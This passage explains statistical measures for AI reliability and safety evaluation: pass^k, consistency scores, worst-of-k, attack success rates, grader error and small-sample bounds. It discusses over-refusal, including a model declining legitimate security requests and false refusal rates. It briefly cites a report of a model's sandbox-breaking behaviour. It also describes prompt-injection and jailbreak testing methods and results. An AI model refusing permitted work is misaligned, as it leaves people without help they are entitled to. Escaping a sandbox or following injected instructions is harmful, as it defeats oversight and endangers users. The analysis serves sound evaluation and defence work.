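Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by about nine points on a single run and by thirty points on pass^20, which counts a task only if all twenty runs succeed. If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5 per cent chance of success on every task, its pass^20 would be 0.665^20, or about 0.03 per cent. Its actual pass^20 is 47.53 per cent, so it does a large group of tasks dependably. A company that could identify those tasks might let the agent handle them alone and send the rest to its staff.

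Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.35 per cent of tasks and every time on 10.93 per cent, so its results varied between runs on about 78 per cent of them. Retrying would help only if someone noticed the failures, and Li and colleagues found that many failed runs ended normally after making valid changes to the databases. The simulated customer's replies can also vary between runs, so some of the inconsistency may come from the customer rather than the agent.

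The gap between the mean success rate and pass^k is smaller where agents do well on most tasks and the tester requires fewer successes. *GRADUS* (2026) reports that on tau²-bench, another customer-service test, Claude Opus 4.5 had a mean success rate of 0.90 and a pass^3 of 0.82, compared with 0.86 and 0.76 for GPT-5.2. An agent the researchers trained almost matched Claude Opus 4.5 on the mean, at 0.89, but its pass^3 was 0.78.

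The choice of measure can also change which model comes first. *ClawTrack* (2026) ran 20 models three times on each of 229 tasks without images. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass@3, at 76.4 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.8 beat it on pass^3, with 51.1 per cent. The ranking also depends on the type of task. On 91 tasks with images, Claude Opus 4.8 came second on pass@3 with 46.2 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.7 came eighth with 25.6 per cent. Their pass^3 scores on those tasks were 16.5 and 4.4 per cent, respectively.

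Long scientific tasks remain hard to complete even once. *scBench-Long* (2026) gave agents 21 long analyses of single-cell data. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 16 of its 63 runs, three per task. It passed eight tasks at least once, six at least twice and two all three times. An agent with the same one-in-four chance on every task would pass about twelve at least once and usually none all three times, so this agent seems to do better on some tasks than on others. When the same model ran in different software, called PI, it again passed eight tasks at least once and two all three times, but only three at least twice. With 21 tasks, a difference of this size between the two setups could easily be chance.

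### When consistency includes consistent failure

To measure reliability separately from accuracy, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. One test was GAIA, 165 tasks for a general assistant that involve browsing the web and reading files. The other was a set of 26 airline tasks from tau-bench, the forerunner of tau²-bench, chosen because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent did every task five times. Where possible, the researchers set the models to always choose the most probable next word, so some agents may be less consistent in normal use.

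If p is an agent's success rate on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

C = (2p − 1)²

and the agent's overall figure is the average over tasks. An agent that always fails has p = 0, so C = (0 − 1)² = 1, a perfect score. The formula can't tell it apart from an agent that always succeeds:

| Success rate on every task | Outcome consistency | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.0003 |
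| 0.5 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

This symmetry follows from the aim of leaving accuracy out, and an operator may well prefer an agent that always fails a given task to one that fails it unpredictably. But consistency needs to appear next to accuracy. Expanding the square and averaging over tasks gives

C = 1 − 4 × (mean − pass^2)

Outcome consistency therefore ranks agents with the same mean success rate exactly as pass^2 does. When agents' means differ, it can rank a much worse agent as equal or better.

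The overall reliability score has the same problem because it averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Predictability measures how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results, and consistency also covers whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time. An agent would have a perfect reliability score of 1 and an accuracy of 1 per cent if it solved the same one task in 100 on every run, in the same way and with the same resources, whatever the wording or tool faults, and always correctly reported whether it had succeeded.

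Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. Overall reliability rose moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA. Models' confidence matched their average success noticeably better, and serious rule-breaking became rarer, but outcome consistency stayed low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

These results show that recent agents still give different outcomes on the same task, but users may nevertheless have gained much in dependability. If an agent's chance of success on every task rises from 20 to 80 per cent, its outcome consistency stays at 0.36, but its chance of succeeding five times in a row rises from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 3. Some older models may have looked consistent because they failed so regularly. The researchers suggest this is why some models were more consistent on GAIA's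 harder tasks.

Their robustness tests used five paraphrases of each task, which GPT-4o wrote in a casual style with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. These are closer to real messages than the polished wordings in RobustAlpacaEval. Sensitivity to the paraphrases differed widely between models, and several models lost considerably more accuracy on GAIA than on tau-bench. A small misreading may do little damage when a customer-service agent has a short list of possible actions, but it can lead an agent on the open web to run a completely different search. The ratio uses average accuracy over the paraphrases, so it doesn't show how an agent does on the worst of the five.

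Most models scored close to the maximum when tools failed. The test injected a fault into 20 per cent of calls, but in the paper's pseudocode the test software retries each faulty call up to three times before it returns an error. The retries have success chances of 30, 50 and 70 per cent, so all three fail with a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5 per cent. An error would therefore reach the agent on only about 2.1 per cent of calls, which makes high scores on this test weak evidence that an agent would cope with a long outage.

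### Ten answers to the same medical question

Worst-of-k scores are also useful for graded answers, where one bad reply may be much worse than another. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, tested six models on 2,069 clinical questions that specialist doctors helped write. For 60 of the questions, they collected ten answers from each model and calculated the expected lowest score for every k from 1 to 10.

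MedGPT, a specialised medical model, had the highest worst-of-k score at every k, though its score had fallen by about a third by k = 10. DeepSeek-R1 fell from between 0.6 and 0.8 for small k to about 0.4 at k = 10, and OpenAI's o3 had reached about 0.4 by k = 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B lost about two thirds of their scores, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ended below 0.1. All of the general-purpose models have newer successors, but these results show that testing one answer per question can miss large drops in worst-case performance.

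Medlinker, which makes MedGPT, employs the paper's first author and several of the other researchers. The result may still be right, but the people who designed the test had an interest in its outcome and may have understood its marking criteria better than any outside developer could. Independent researchers would need to repeat the comparison before a hospital relied on it.

Another difficulty is that DeepSeek-R1 graded all the answers, including its own. On 411 marking criteria for cancer cases, its agreement with the doctors was 0.601, where 1 is perfect agreement. The doctors' average agreement with one another was slightly higher, at 0.625. That is respectable for an automated grader, but the doctors themselves often disagreed about which answers met the criteria. With ten answers per question, a single mistakenly harsh mark can lower the minimum.

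Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result looks especially doubtful. On the full test, it scored 0.10 for diagnosing common conditions, while the other five models scored between 0.55 and 0.90. A gap that large may come from a fault in how the researchers ran or graded the model. If so, its worst-of-ten score reflects the same fault, and taking the minimum over more answers can't correct it.

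## Adversarial failure rates

In a worst-of-ten test, the ten tries are random or chosen by a neutral tester, whereas an attacker chooses each try to make the model fail and usually needs only one to work. The attack success rate (ASR), the standard measure of how often attacks work, can refer to two very different numbers.

### Per attempt and per goal

Suppose that a tester has n attack goals, such as getting a medicines model to reveal another patient's prescriptions, and makes k attempts at each. Let s_ij be 1 if the grader decides that attempt j reached goal i, and 0 otherwise. Then

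ASR per attempt = (1/nk) × the sum of s_ij over all goals and attempts

ASR per goal = (1/n) × the number of goals with s_ij = 1 for at least one attempt j

The per-goal rate is at least as high as the per-attempt rate and at most k times as high. In the reporting grid for the medicines model, 300 of 10,000 attempts succeeded and reached 62 of 200 goals. The same test therefore gives an ASR of 3 per cent per attempt or 31 per cent per goal, and a developer could truthfully publish either.

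Anthropic publishes both the share of prompt injection attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. One test of Claude Opus 5 made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56 per cent of the attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or 32.5 per cent. The two rates can move in opposite directions. When Anthropic added a safeguard to Claude Mythos 5 that inspects incoming material, the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45 to 0.41 per cent, while the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11.

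The per-goal rate matters when an attacker wants one company's customer database and will keep trying. The per-attempt rate applies to someone who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes and gets one try at each. At 0.1 per cent per attempt, that sender will succeed once on average, although the copies tend to succeed or fail together.

Both rates also depend on which attempts count. Some testers stop attacking a goal once they reach it. This leaves the per-goal rate unchanged but can lower the per-attempt rate, because easy goals contribute few attempts while hard ones use all the allowed attempts. In a browser test of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic counted only the attacks that the model encountered. Otherwise, an agent that failed to reach the dangerous page would have looked secure.

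### The threat model

The attack success rate (ASR) depends on the threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do, including the number of attempts allowed. It also depends on the grader's rule for success and the exact system being attacked.

In its system card for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 2.68 per cent of attempts and 27 of 40 scenarios, up from 0.56 per cent and 13 in an earlier test of the model alone. The later test included a product feature that passes some requests, mainly those that look like hacking, to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which answered 57 per cent of the requests sent to Opus 5. Opus 4.8 had been much easier to attack in the earlier test, so this fallback probably explains most of the increase. The later test is closer to what customers use.

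Anthropic calls its threat model for these tests deliberately permissive. The attacker, an automated tool from the security firm Gray Swan, practises on the test scenarios and then gets 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and every attempt increases their risk of detection. The results are therefore useful as a stress test but don't reliably predict how often customers' agents will follow an injected instruction.

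### Robust accuracy on images

Researchers who attack image classifiers have long used a stricter measure. Let f be the classifier, x an image and y its correct label. For a bound ε on how much the attacker may change the image,

robust accuracy = the share of test images for which f(x′) = y for every x′ within distance ε of x

A common measure of the distance between an original image and an altered one is the largest change to any single colour value. With values from 0 to 255, the bound might be 8, small enough that a person sees the same picture. The model counts as correct on an image only if no change within the bound causes an error, so the metric takes the worst case for each image and then averages over images.

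This threat model is unusually precise because a single number, ε, limits what the attacker may do, and grading only requires comparing two labels. Attacks on language models have no agreed equivalent of ε, and deciding whether a reply is harmful takes judgement.

Nobody can check every permitted picture, so testers have to search for errors. A tiny image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and each can take up to 17 values within the bound, which gives as many as 17^3072 pictures. Suppose a classifier is right on 940 of 1,000 unaltered images, and one attack finds errors on 340 of those 940. The measured robust accuracy is 60 per cent. If a second attack raises the total with known errors to 450, the figure falls to 49 per cent, and a third attack could lower it again.

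For some classifiers, a proof can show that no permitted change to a given image causes an error. If such proofs cover 420 of the 1,000 images, the true robust accuracy lies between 42 and 49 per cent. The system cards for Claude models report only what searches found, so they give no comparable upper limit on what a better search could find.

### A lower bound for stronger attackers

A correctly graded success proves that an attack exists, but a search may find nothing because it was too weak. A measured attack success rate (ASR) is therefore a lower bound on what a stronger attacker would achieve against the same system and goals, since an attacker who can do everything the tester did, and more, will reach at least as many goals. This bound may not hold if the grader counts harmless replies as successes, and repeated attempts create more chances for that error.

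The gap can be enormous. Gray Swan trained a new version of its attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios, again with 200 attempts at each. Anthropic reports these results for models that reason before they answer, without the extra safeguard against injection:

| Model | Earlier attacker: attempts | Earlier attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker: attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios |
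|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |

Opus 5 looked safer than either Fable model against the earlier attacker, but it had the highest failure rate of the four against the stronger one. The gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 grew from almost zero to 30 points. A weak attack can therefore rank models in the wrong order as well as understate every rate.

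All the successful attacks in the Fable 5.1 test came through the older fallback model, which answered about 64 per cent of requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This is encouraging but doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would have withstood the rest, because a filter decided which model answered each request and may have sent the most dangerous ones to the fallback.

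### How the rate grows with the number of attempts

If each attempt at a goal has the same independent chance p of success, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore the same as pass@k for a single task:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, provides a test of this formula. Gray Swan measured its resistance with the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which contains attacks from a public contest that had worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates as 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for 100. The table compares them with two calculations:

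| Attempts | Reported | If p is 4.7% for every goal | If p is 7.46% for 63% of goals and zero for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

Assuming a constant p gives a fairly accurate per-goal rate at ten attempts but a poor one at 100. It predicts that almost every goal will be achieved within 100 attempts, but 37 per cent were not. The obvious explanation is that goals differ in difficulty. For a given average p, such differences can only lower the per-goal rate, because later attempts at an easy goal add little when an earlier one has usually succeeded.

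The last column is one invented mixture that happens to fit, so it does not prove that 37 per cent of goals are out of reach. If each attempt at those goals had a one in 10,000 chance of success, the rate at 100 attempts would be only 0.4 percentage points higher, but the rate at 10,000 attempts would be about 86 per cent. It is therefore hard to tell from results for up to 100 attempts whether a goal is out of reach or just takes more attempts.

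Attempts may also not be independent. Variations on one idea tend to fail together, so the chance that at least one attempt succeeds grows more slowly as attempts are added. An attacker who learns from each refusal can make it grow faster.

The formula also predicts poorly for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as such an agent in 14 scenarios, and 0.54 per cent of 2,800 attacks succeeded. If attacks had the same chance of success in every scenario, 200 attempts at each would be expected to break about nine of the 14. Instead, all the successes came in one scenario, where about 7.5 per cent of attempts worked. Fixing the weakness in that scenario would bring the measured rate to zero.

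The technology news site VentureBeat reports that the older Claude Opus 4.6 had a failure rate of 17.8 per cent after one adversarial attempt on a screen-based system and 78.6 per cent after 200. If every attempt had the same independent chance of causing a failure, the rate after 200 would be almost 100 per cent. The same model had no failures in 200 attempts in a coding environment, so a single failure rate for the model would not have described either setting.

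### Injection figures from system cards

Anthropic has since replaced ART with the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark. Anthropic's models had scored at or near the best possible result on ART for several releases, which left little room to tell them apart. Gray Swan built IPI with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. IPI has newer scenarios and also covers agents that operate a computer through its screen. The figures below are per-goal rates.

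| Test | Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | – | 63% |
| IPI, 28 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | – | 2.0% | – |
| IPI, 37 scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | – |
| IPI, 37 scenarios | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | – |

The 63 and 2.0 per cent in the first two rows can't be compared directly. Part of the difference comes from allowing 100 attempts in one test and 15 in the other. Even with equal attempts, the two benchmarks contain different scenarios and attacks, and these figures don't show how hard one is relative to the other. Comparing the two models would require running Opus 4.5 on IPI or Opus 5 on ART. Anthropic could make a fair comparison within the 28-scenario test, where the rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0 per cent for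 Opus 5.

The middle rows show Opus 5 on two editions of the same benchmark. Its attack success rate within 15 attempts more than doubled on the later edition, which has nine more scenarios, uses 1,804 attacks instead of 1,130, and allows fallbacks to older models. For the two Fable models, Anthropic found that attacks succeeded no more often on fallback replies than on direct ones, so the new scenarios and attacks probably account for most of Opus 5's increase.

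The overall rate can also hide a much higher rate for one type of task. For Fable 5.1, the rate within 15 attempts is 1.0 per cent overall, but 4.1 per cent for operating a screen, 0.3 per cent for coding and 0.0 per cent for other tool use. The 4.1 per cent rate is the relevant one for a company that lets the agent click through its accounting software.

Comparisons between developers need more care. In the 37-scenario test, the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a failure rate of 9.2 per cent within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24 and 53 per cent. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without protections specific to prompt injection, but the rivals' public versions may have included some, which would make Claude's lead look smaller than it is. The test also leaves out models that contestants had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model make it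 look worse than its rivals.

Developers' own documents are even harder to compare. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that they differed in which prompt-injection tests they reported, if any. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates when an attacker addresses GPT-5.6 directly and higher rates when the attack arrives through tools or outside content. A difference between two developers' failure rates may therefore reflect only which attack route each tested.

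### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) generalize these cautions in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a medical trial estimates survival among all patients with the disease. A threat model defines that probability and must specify a rule for success, a population of attack goals and the conditions under which the attacker works.

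On this account, a comparison is justified if the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each test measures its own probability accurately (measurement validity). A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would lack conceptual coherence, however many patients it enrolled.

Attack research fairly often makes the mistake of comparing success rates based on different numbers of responses. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison on Llama 2 13B, in which a new method succeeded 89 per cent of the time and an established one 31 per cent. The new method drew 392 responses for each goal and submitted the most promising to the grader, while the established method drew only one. Even if each response had only a one per cent chance of success, 392 of them would include at least one success 98 per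 cent of the time. The new method may still be better, but these two figures don't establish that. Repeating unaltered requests can also produce high success rates, so Chouldechova and colleagues want every new attack to beat that baseline with the same number of responses.

An adversarial failure rate can mislead if the test requests don't break the rules they are meant to break. One large study used 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' rules, and between 31 and 52 per cent of them "succeeded" on the first try with no attack. Some asked for nothing objectionable, such as an explanation of how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests in the political activities category and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high success rate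 on such requests may show only that the model is helpful.

It can also fail because of the grader. Let α be the true rate of success, t the share of real successes that the grader recognises and u the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For one response per goal, the expected measured rate is

t × α + u × (1 − α)

The paper gives an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50 per cent and the grader is right 80 per cent of the time on each, but the measured rates are 46 and 60 per cent. This happens if t is 0.76 and u is 0.16 for the first system, and t is 0.90 and u is 0.30 for the second. Using the same grader for both systems therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, even if it is equally accurate on both. In practice, graders have mistaken a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour much more often than they made such mistakes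 with other models.

Taken strictly, the argument undermines most comparisons between failure rates from different papers. It doesn't affect the use of attacks to find faults, where one real example is enough. The hardest requirement to meet is a population of goals, because attackers don't publish a list that testers could sample from. In practice, the test's designers choose the population, so a claim that one model is safer than another holds only for goals like the ones they chose. Comparisons within one shared test, at the same budget, are the least affected, provided that someone has checked the grader separately on each model's replies.

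### Eight attacks and three graders

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of grader and budget can matter. The researchers ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), with 50 harmful requests for each model, or 150 request-model pairs per attack.

Three graders scored the replies. Keyword matching counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A classifier trained on human preferences gives each reply a risk score. A larger Qwen3 model uses written criteria to judge whether the reply refuses and, if it doesn't, how specific and convincing it is.

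| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack with the largest gap | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The attack in the first row ranked first of the eight under keyword matching and last under the written criteria. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies to it, and 31 restated the request without using a refusal phrase or giving any help.

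For DeepInception, the Qwen3 grader counted 56 successes where the trained classifier counted none, so it wasn't always the stricter of the two. The researchers had no independent human labels for the replies, so they can't say how often each grader was wrong. The 31 useless replies are good evidence against keyword matching, but it remains unclear which of the other two graders is more accurate.

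The researchers then changed how many replies two attacks on Vicuna could use per request, with Qwen3 as the grader. In the main test, DeepInception got one reply and succeeded on 32 per cent of requests. The rewriting attack could use up to 25 replies, spread over five separate searches, and succeeded on 64 per cent. When both attacks had a limit of five replies, the ranking reversed, with DeepInception succeeding on 66 per cent and rewriting on 16 per cent.

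This reversal can't be attributed entirely to the smaller budget, because rewriting also went from five searches to one and so had fewer starting points. Attacks given the same number of replies can also differ in effort, since some use extra models and much more computing power. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim statistical significance, as they used 50 requests and didn't repeat the whole experiment. DeepInception's increase still fits the earlier pattern, because a constant 32 per cent chance of success per reply would have given about 85 per cent after five replies, well above the 66 per cent they observed. They recommend publishing the success rate at several budgets, which would let readers compare attacks at the budget that concerns them.

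### Why refusing everything gives a perfect rate

Attack success rate (ASR) counts only harmful successes, so it needs a measure of usefulness beside it. A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero, as does an agent that never opens an email. Robust accuracy avoids this problem because it requires the right answer. A classifier that labels every picture a cat never changes its answer under attack, but it is marked wrong on every picture of a dog.

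A model that refuses more malicious requests may also help with fewer legitimate ones. Anthropic gave its coding agents 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate ones about computer security, such as analysing the output of an authorised security test, and ran each ten times. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.37 per cent of the malicious requests and Claude Opus 5 refused 89.00 per cent, so Sonnet 5 would look safer on that measure alone. But Sonnet 5 helped with only 91.55 per cent of the legitimate requests, compared with 99.82 per cent for Opus 5. Anthropic also notes that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but refuses legitimate ones more often.

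Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how many requests are malicious and how much damage they could do. Suppose that one in 1,000 such requests is malicious and that the test requests resemble real ones. Over a million requests, choosing Sonnet 5 instead of Opus 5 would stop about 34 more malicious tasks and leave about 83,000 more legitimate ones undone. That might be worthwhile if each malicious task could do enormous damage, but clearly not if most would only be a nuisance.

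The over-refusal rate, also called the false refusal rate, is the share of harmless requests that a model declines. Anthropic measures it with harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Without instructions from an app, Claude Fable 5.1 refused none of them and Sonnet 5 refused 0.59 per cent. In the Claude.ai app, Fable 5.1 refused 0.34 per cent and Sonnet 5 refused 1.54 per cent. These rates don't include requests that a safeguard outside the model can stop or divert. On the injection benchmark, for example, 23 per cent of Fable 5.1's runs fell back to an older model.

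Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the safeguards on the next version, Fable 5.2, blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests in early testing. Anthropic says they are as robust as before. If so, many of the earlier blocks were probably mistakes, but a tester would have to grade a sample of the blocked requests to know how many. For agents, the equivalent check is to measure how many of the user's own tasks the agent completes, with and without an attack in progress.

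Comparing the two kinds of rate also shows when a defence does not distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones. Suppose a developer makes a model refuse half of all requests at random. The per-attempt ASR halves, and so does the share of legitimate requests that get help. But an attacker can ask again. If each attempt's chance of success fell from 10 to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts would fall only from 99.5 to 92.3 per cent.

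## Sample sizes and grading errors in the tail

The worst five per cent of a 100-case test is only five cases, compared with 100 cases in a test of 2,000. A tail statistic depends on this small part of the data, so a few unlucky draws or wrong grades can change it a lot.

### What a clean run of tests establishes

If a model fails with probability p and the trials are independent, it gets through n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. To find an upper bound on p with 95 per cent confidence, the tester looks for the value at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

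(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. It works well for samples of more than about 30. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. Supporting a claim of 99.9 per cent reliability takes about 3,000 clean trials, and 99.999 per cent takes about 300,000. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives a figure of roughly three billion clean trials for a limit of one failure in a billion runs.

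Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such trials to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. Thoroughness matters for graders too, because if a grader catches only half of a model's failures, 3,000 trials with no recorded failures support an upper bound of 0.2 per cent on the failure rate instead of 0.1 per cent.

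*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. The sample size is then the number of questions in the subgroup. One in 600 questions in the medicines model's June log was about a newborn, so a random sample of 3,000 would contain about five. Five is too few for the approximation, and the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/5), gives a bound of 45 per cent. A model could therefore make no errors on the 3,000 sampled questions and still get nearly half of all newborn questions wrong.

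A test can still support a low failure rate if it contains some failures, but it has to be larger. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives the number of trials needed to show with 90 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below 5 per cent:

| Failures observed | Trials needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 1,202 | 4.2% |

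The tester has to choose a row before starting. Someone who plans 45 trials, sees one failure and continues to 77 has given the model a second chance to pass. A model with a true failure rate of 5 per cent would pass the first stage about 10 per cent of the time and one of the two stages about 14.5 per cent of the time, so the true confidence is closer to 85 per cent than 90. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses confidence bounds that stay valid whenever the tester stops, which requires somewhat more trials.

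Estimating a rare failure rate takes far more data than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million random samples. Those samples would contain about 100 failures, which gives a relative error of about 10 per cent, since the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures.

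### An interval for the fifth percentile

The fifth percentile has a confidence interval that requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. Each case has a 5 per cent chance of scoring below the true fifth percentile (leaving ties aside), so the number of cases that do, B, follows a binomial distribution. The r-th lowest score is below the true percentile if B is at least r, and the s-th lowest is above it if B is less than s. Therefore

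chance that the interval from the r-th to the s-th lowest score contains the fifth percentile = P(r ≤ B ≤ s − 1)

With 100 cases, the interval from the lowest score to the tenth lowest contains the true fifth percentile about 97 per cent of the time, and possibly more often if scores can tie. It misses if no case scores below the percentile (0.6 per cent) or if ten or more do (2.8 per cent).

For model B, which scored 0 four times and 0.20 six times, this interval runs from 0 to 0.20, so a hundred answers are too few to tell whether its true fifth percentile corresponds to a mostly wrong answer or a dangerous dose. With 1,000 cases, an interval with about 95 per cent coverage would run from roughly the 37th lowest score to the 64th.

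Sometimes a tester only wants a score that is safely below the fifth percentile. The lowest of n scores is at or below that percentile with probability 1 − 0.95^n, which first exceeds 95 per cent when n is 59. Nuclear engineers apply the same calculation, known as Wilks' formula, to the highest output of a safety simulation. *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools* attributes the formula's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation.

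The lowest of 59 scores is a cautious lower bound on the fifth percentile but a poor estimate of it. On average, only one sixtieth of the population scores below that lowest score, so it is closer to the second percentile. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) tested Wilks' formula in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*. For a distribution whose true 95th percentile was 1.645, the formula gave 2.313, about 41 per cent too high.

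The lowest score in a batch of 59 is also unstable. Pal and Makai, in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, object that repeating the search can easily produce a more extreme value. A second batch of 59 will have a lower minimum than the first about half the time. A tester who can run 93 cases can use the second-lowest score instead, with the same 95 per cent guarantee, so that one good answer wrongly graded 0 will not set the bound by itself.

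### Bootstrap intervals for the tail average

No equally simple formula exists for the tail average, so testers often use the bootstrap, which treats the observed scores as if they were the whole population. A program draws 100 scores at random from the 100 in the test, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the tail average of the new set, repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that holds the middle 95 per cent of the results. For model B, whose worst five answers average 0.04, that range is 0 to 0.20.

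The bootstrap can't draw a score that the test never produced. If a model scores 0.90 on 98 per cent of questions and 0 on the other 2 per cent, the true average of its worst 5 per cent of scores is (0.02 × 0 + 0.03 × 0.90) / 0.05 = 0.54. About 13 per cent of 100-case tests will contain none of the zeros. Every score in those tests is 0.90, so every resample is the same and the interval runs from 0.90 to 0.90. A 95 per cent interval therefore misses the true value at least 13 per cent of the time, and these misses occur in the tests where the model looks best.

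Small samples also make the tail average too high on average. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true average of the worst five per cent is 0.025. In a test of 20 cases, the worst five per cent is the single lowest score, which averages 0.048. The expected tail average is 0.030 with 100 cases and 0.0255 with 1,000. A developer who runs a smaller test will therefore tend to report a better tail average for the same model.

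The bootstrap does even worse with the minimum. About 63 per cent of resamples contain the lowest observed score and so have the same minimum, and none can have a lower one. The spread of these minimums therefore can't be used to estimate how bad the next 1,000 answers might be.

### Why minimums look bad

Adding cases to a test can lower its minimum score but never raise it. If a model recommends a dangerous dose once in 200 answers, a test of 100 cases has a 39 per cent chance of including at least one such answer, and a test of 1,000 has a 99 per cent chance. The larger test will usually have a lower minimum even though the model is the same. Minimums are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of cases. The worst-of-k estimate is one way to work out what minimum a large test would be expected to have with fewer cases.

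The lowest score among many groups has a similar bias. If a model's true accuracy is 90 per cent on each of 20 groups, and each group has 50 test cases, the group scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. The lowest of the 20 scores will average between 81 and 82 per cent, and there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one group scores 80 per cent or less. It would be a mistake to report that the model serves the lowest-scoring group badly, because its low score is due to chance.

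A tester can allow for this by calculating how low the minimum would fall by chance if all the groups were equal. Here, the lowest group would score 76 per cent or below in about 6 per cent of tests, and 74 per cent or below in about 2 per cent. An observed minimum of 74 per cent is therefore fairly good evidence of a real gap. For a single group chosen in advance, even 80 per cent would be surprising. Increasing each group to 500 cases would reduce the standard deviation to 1.3 points.

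Chance can also hide a bad group. Suppose one of the 20 groups has a true accuracy of 84 per cent. In a sample of 50, it will often score higher than the lowest-scoring of the other 19, and the tester may then investigate the wrong group.

### Related cases and repeated runs

All these calculations assume independent cases. A tester who asks 300 questions ten times each gets 3,000 answers, but not 3,000 independent trials of how the model handles new questions. If the question alone determines whether the model fails, the nine repeats of each question add no information, and a test with no failures supports an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

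Most tests fall somewhere between these extremes. For clusters of m cases, a common approximation is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

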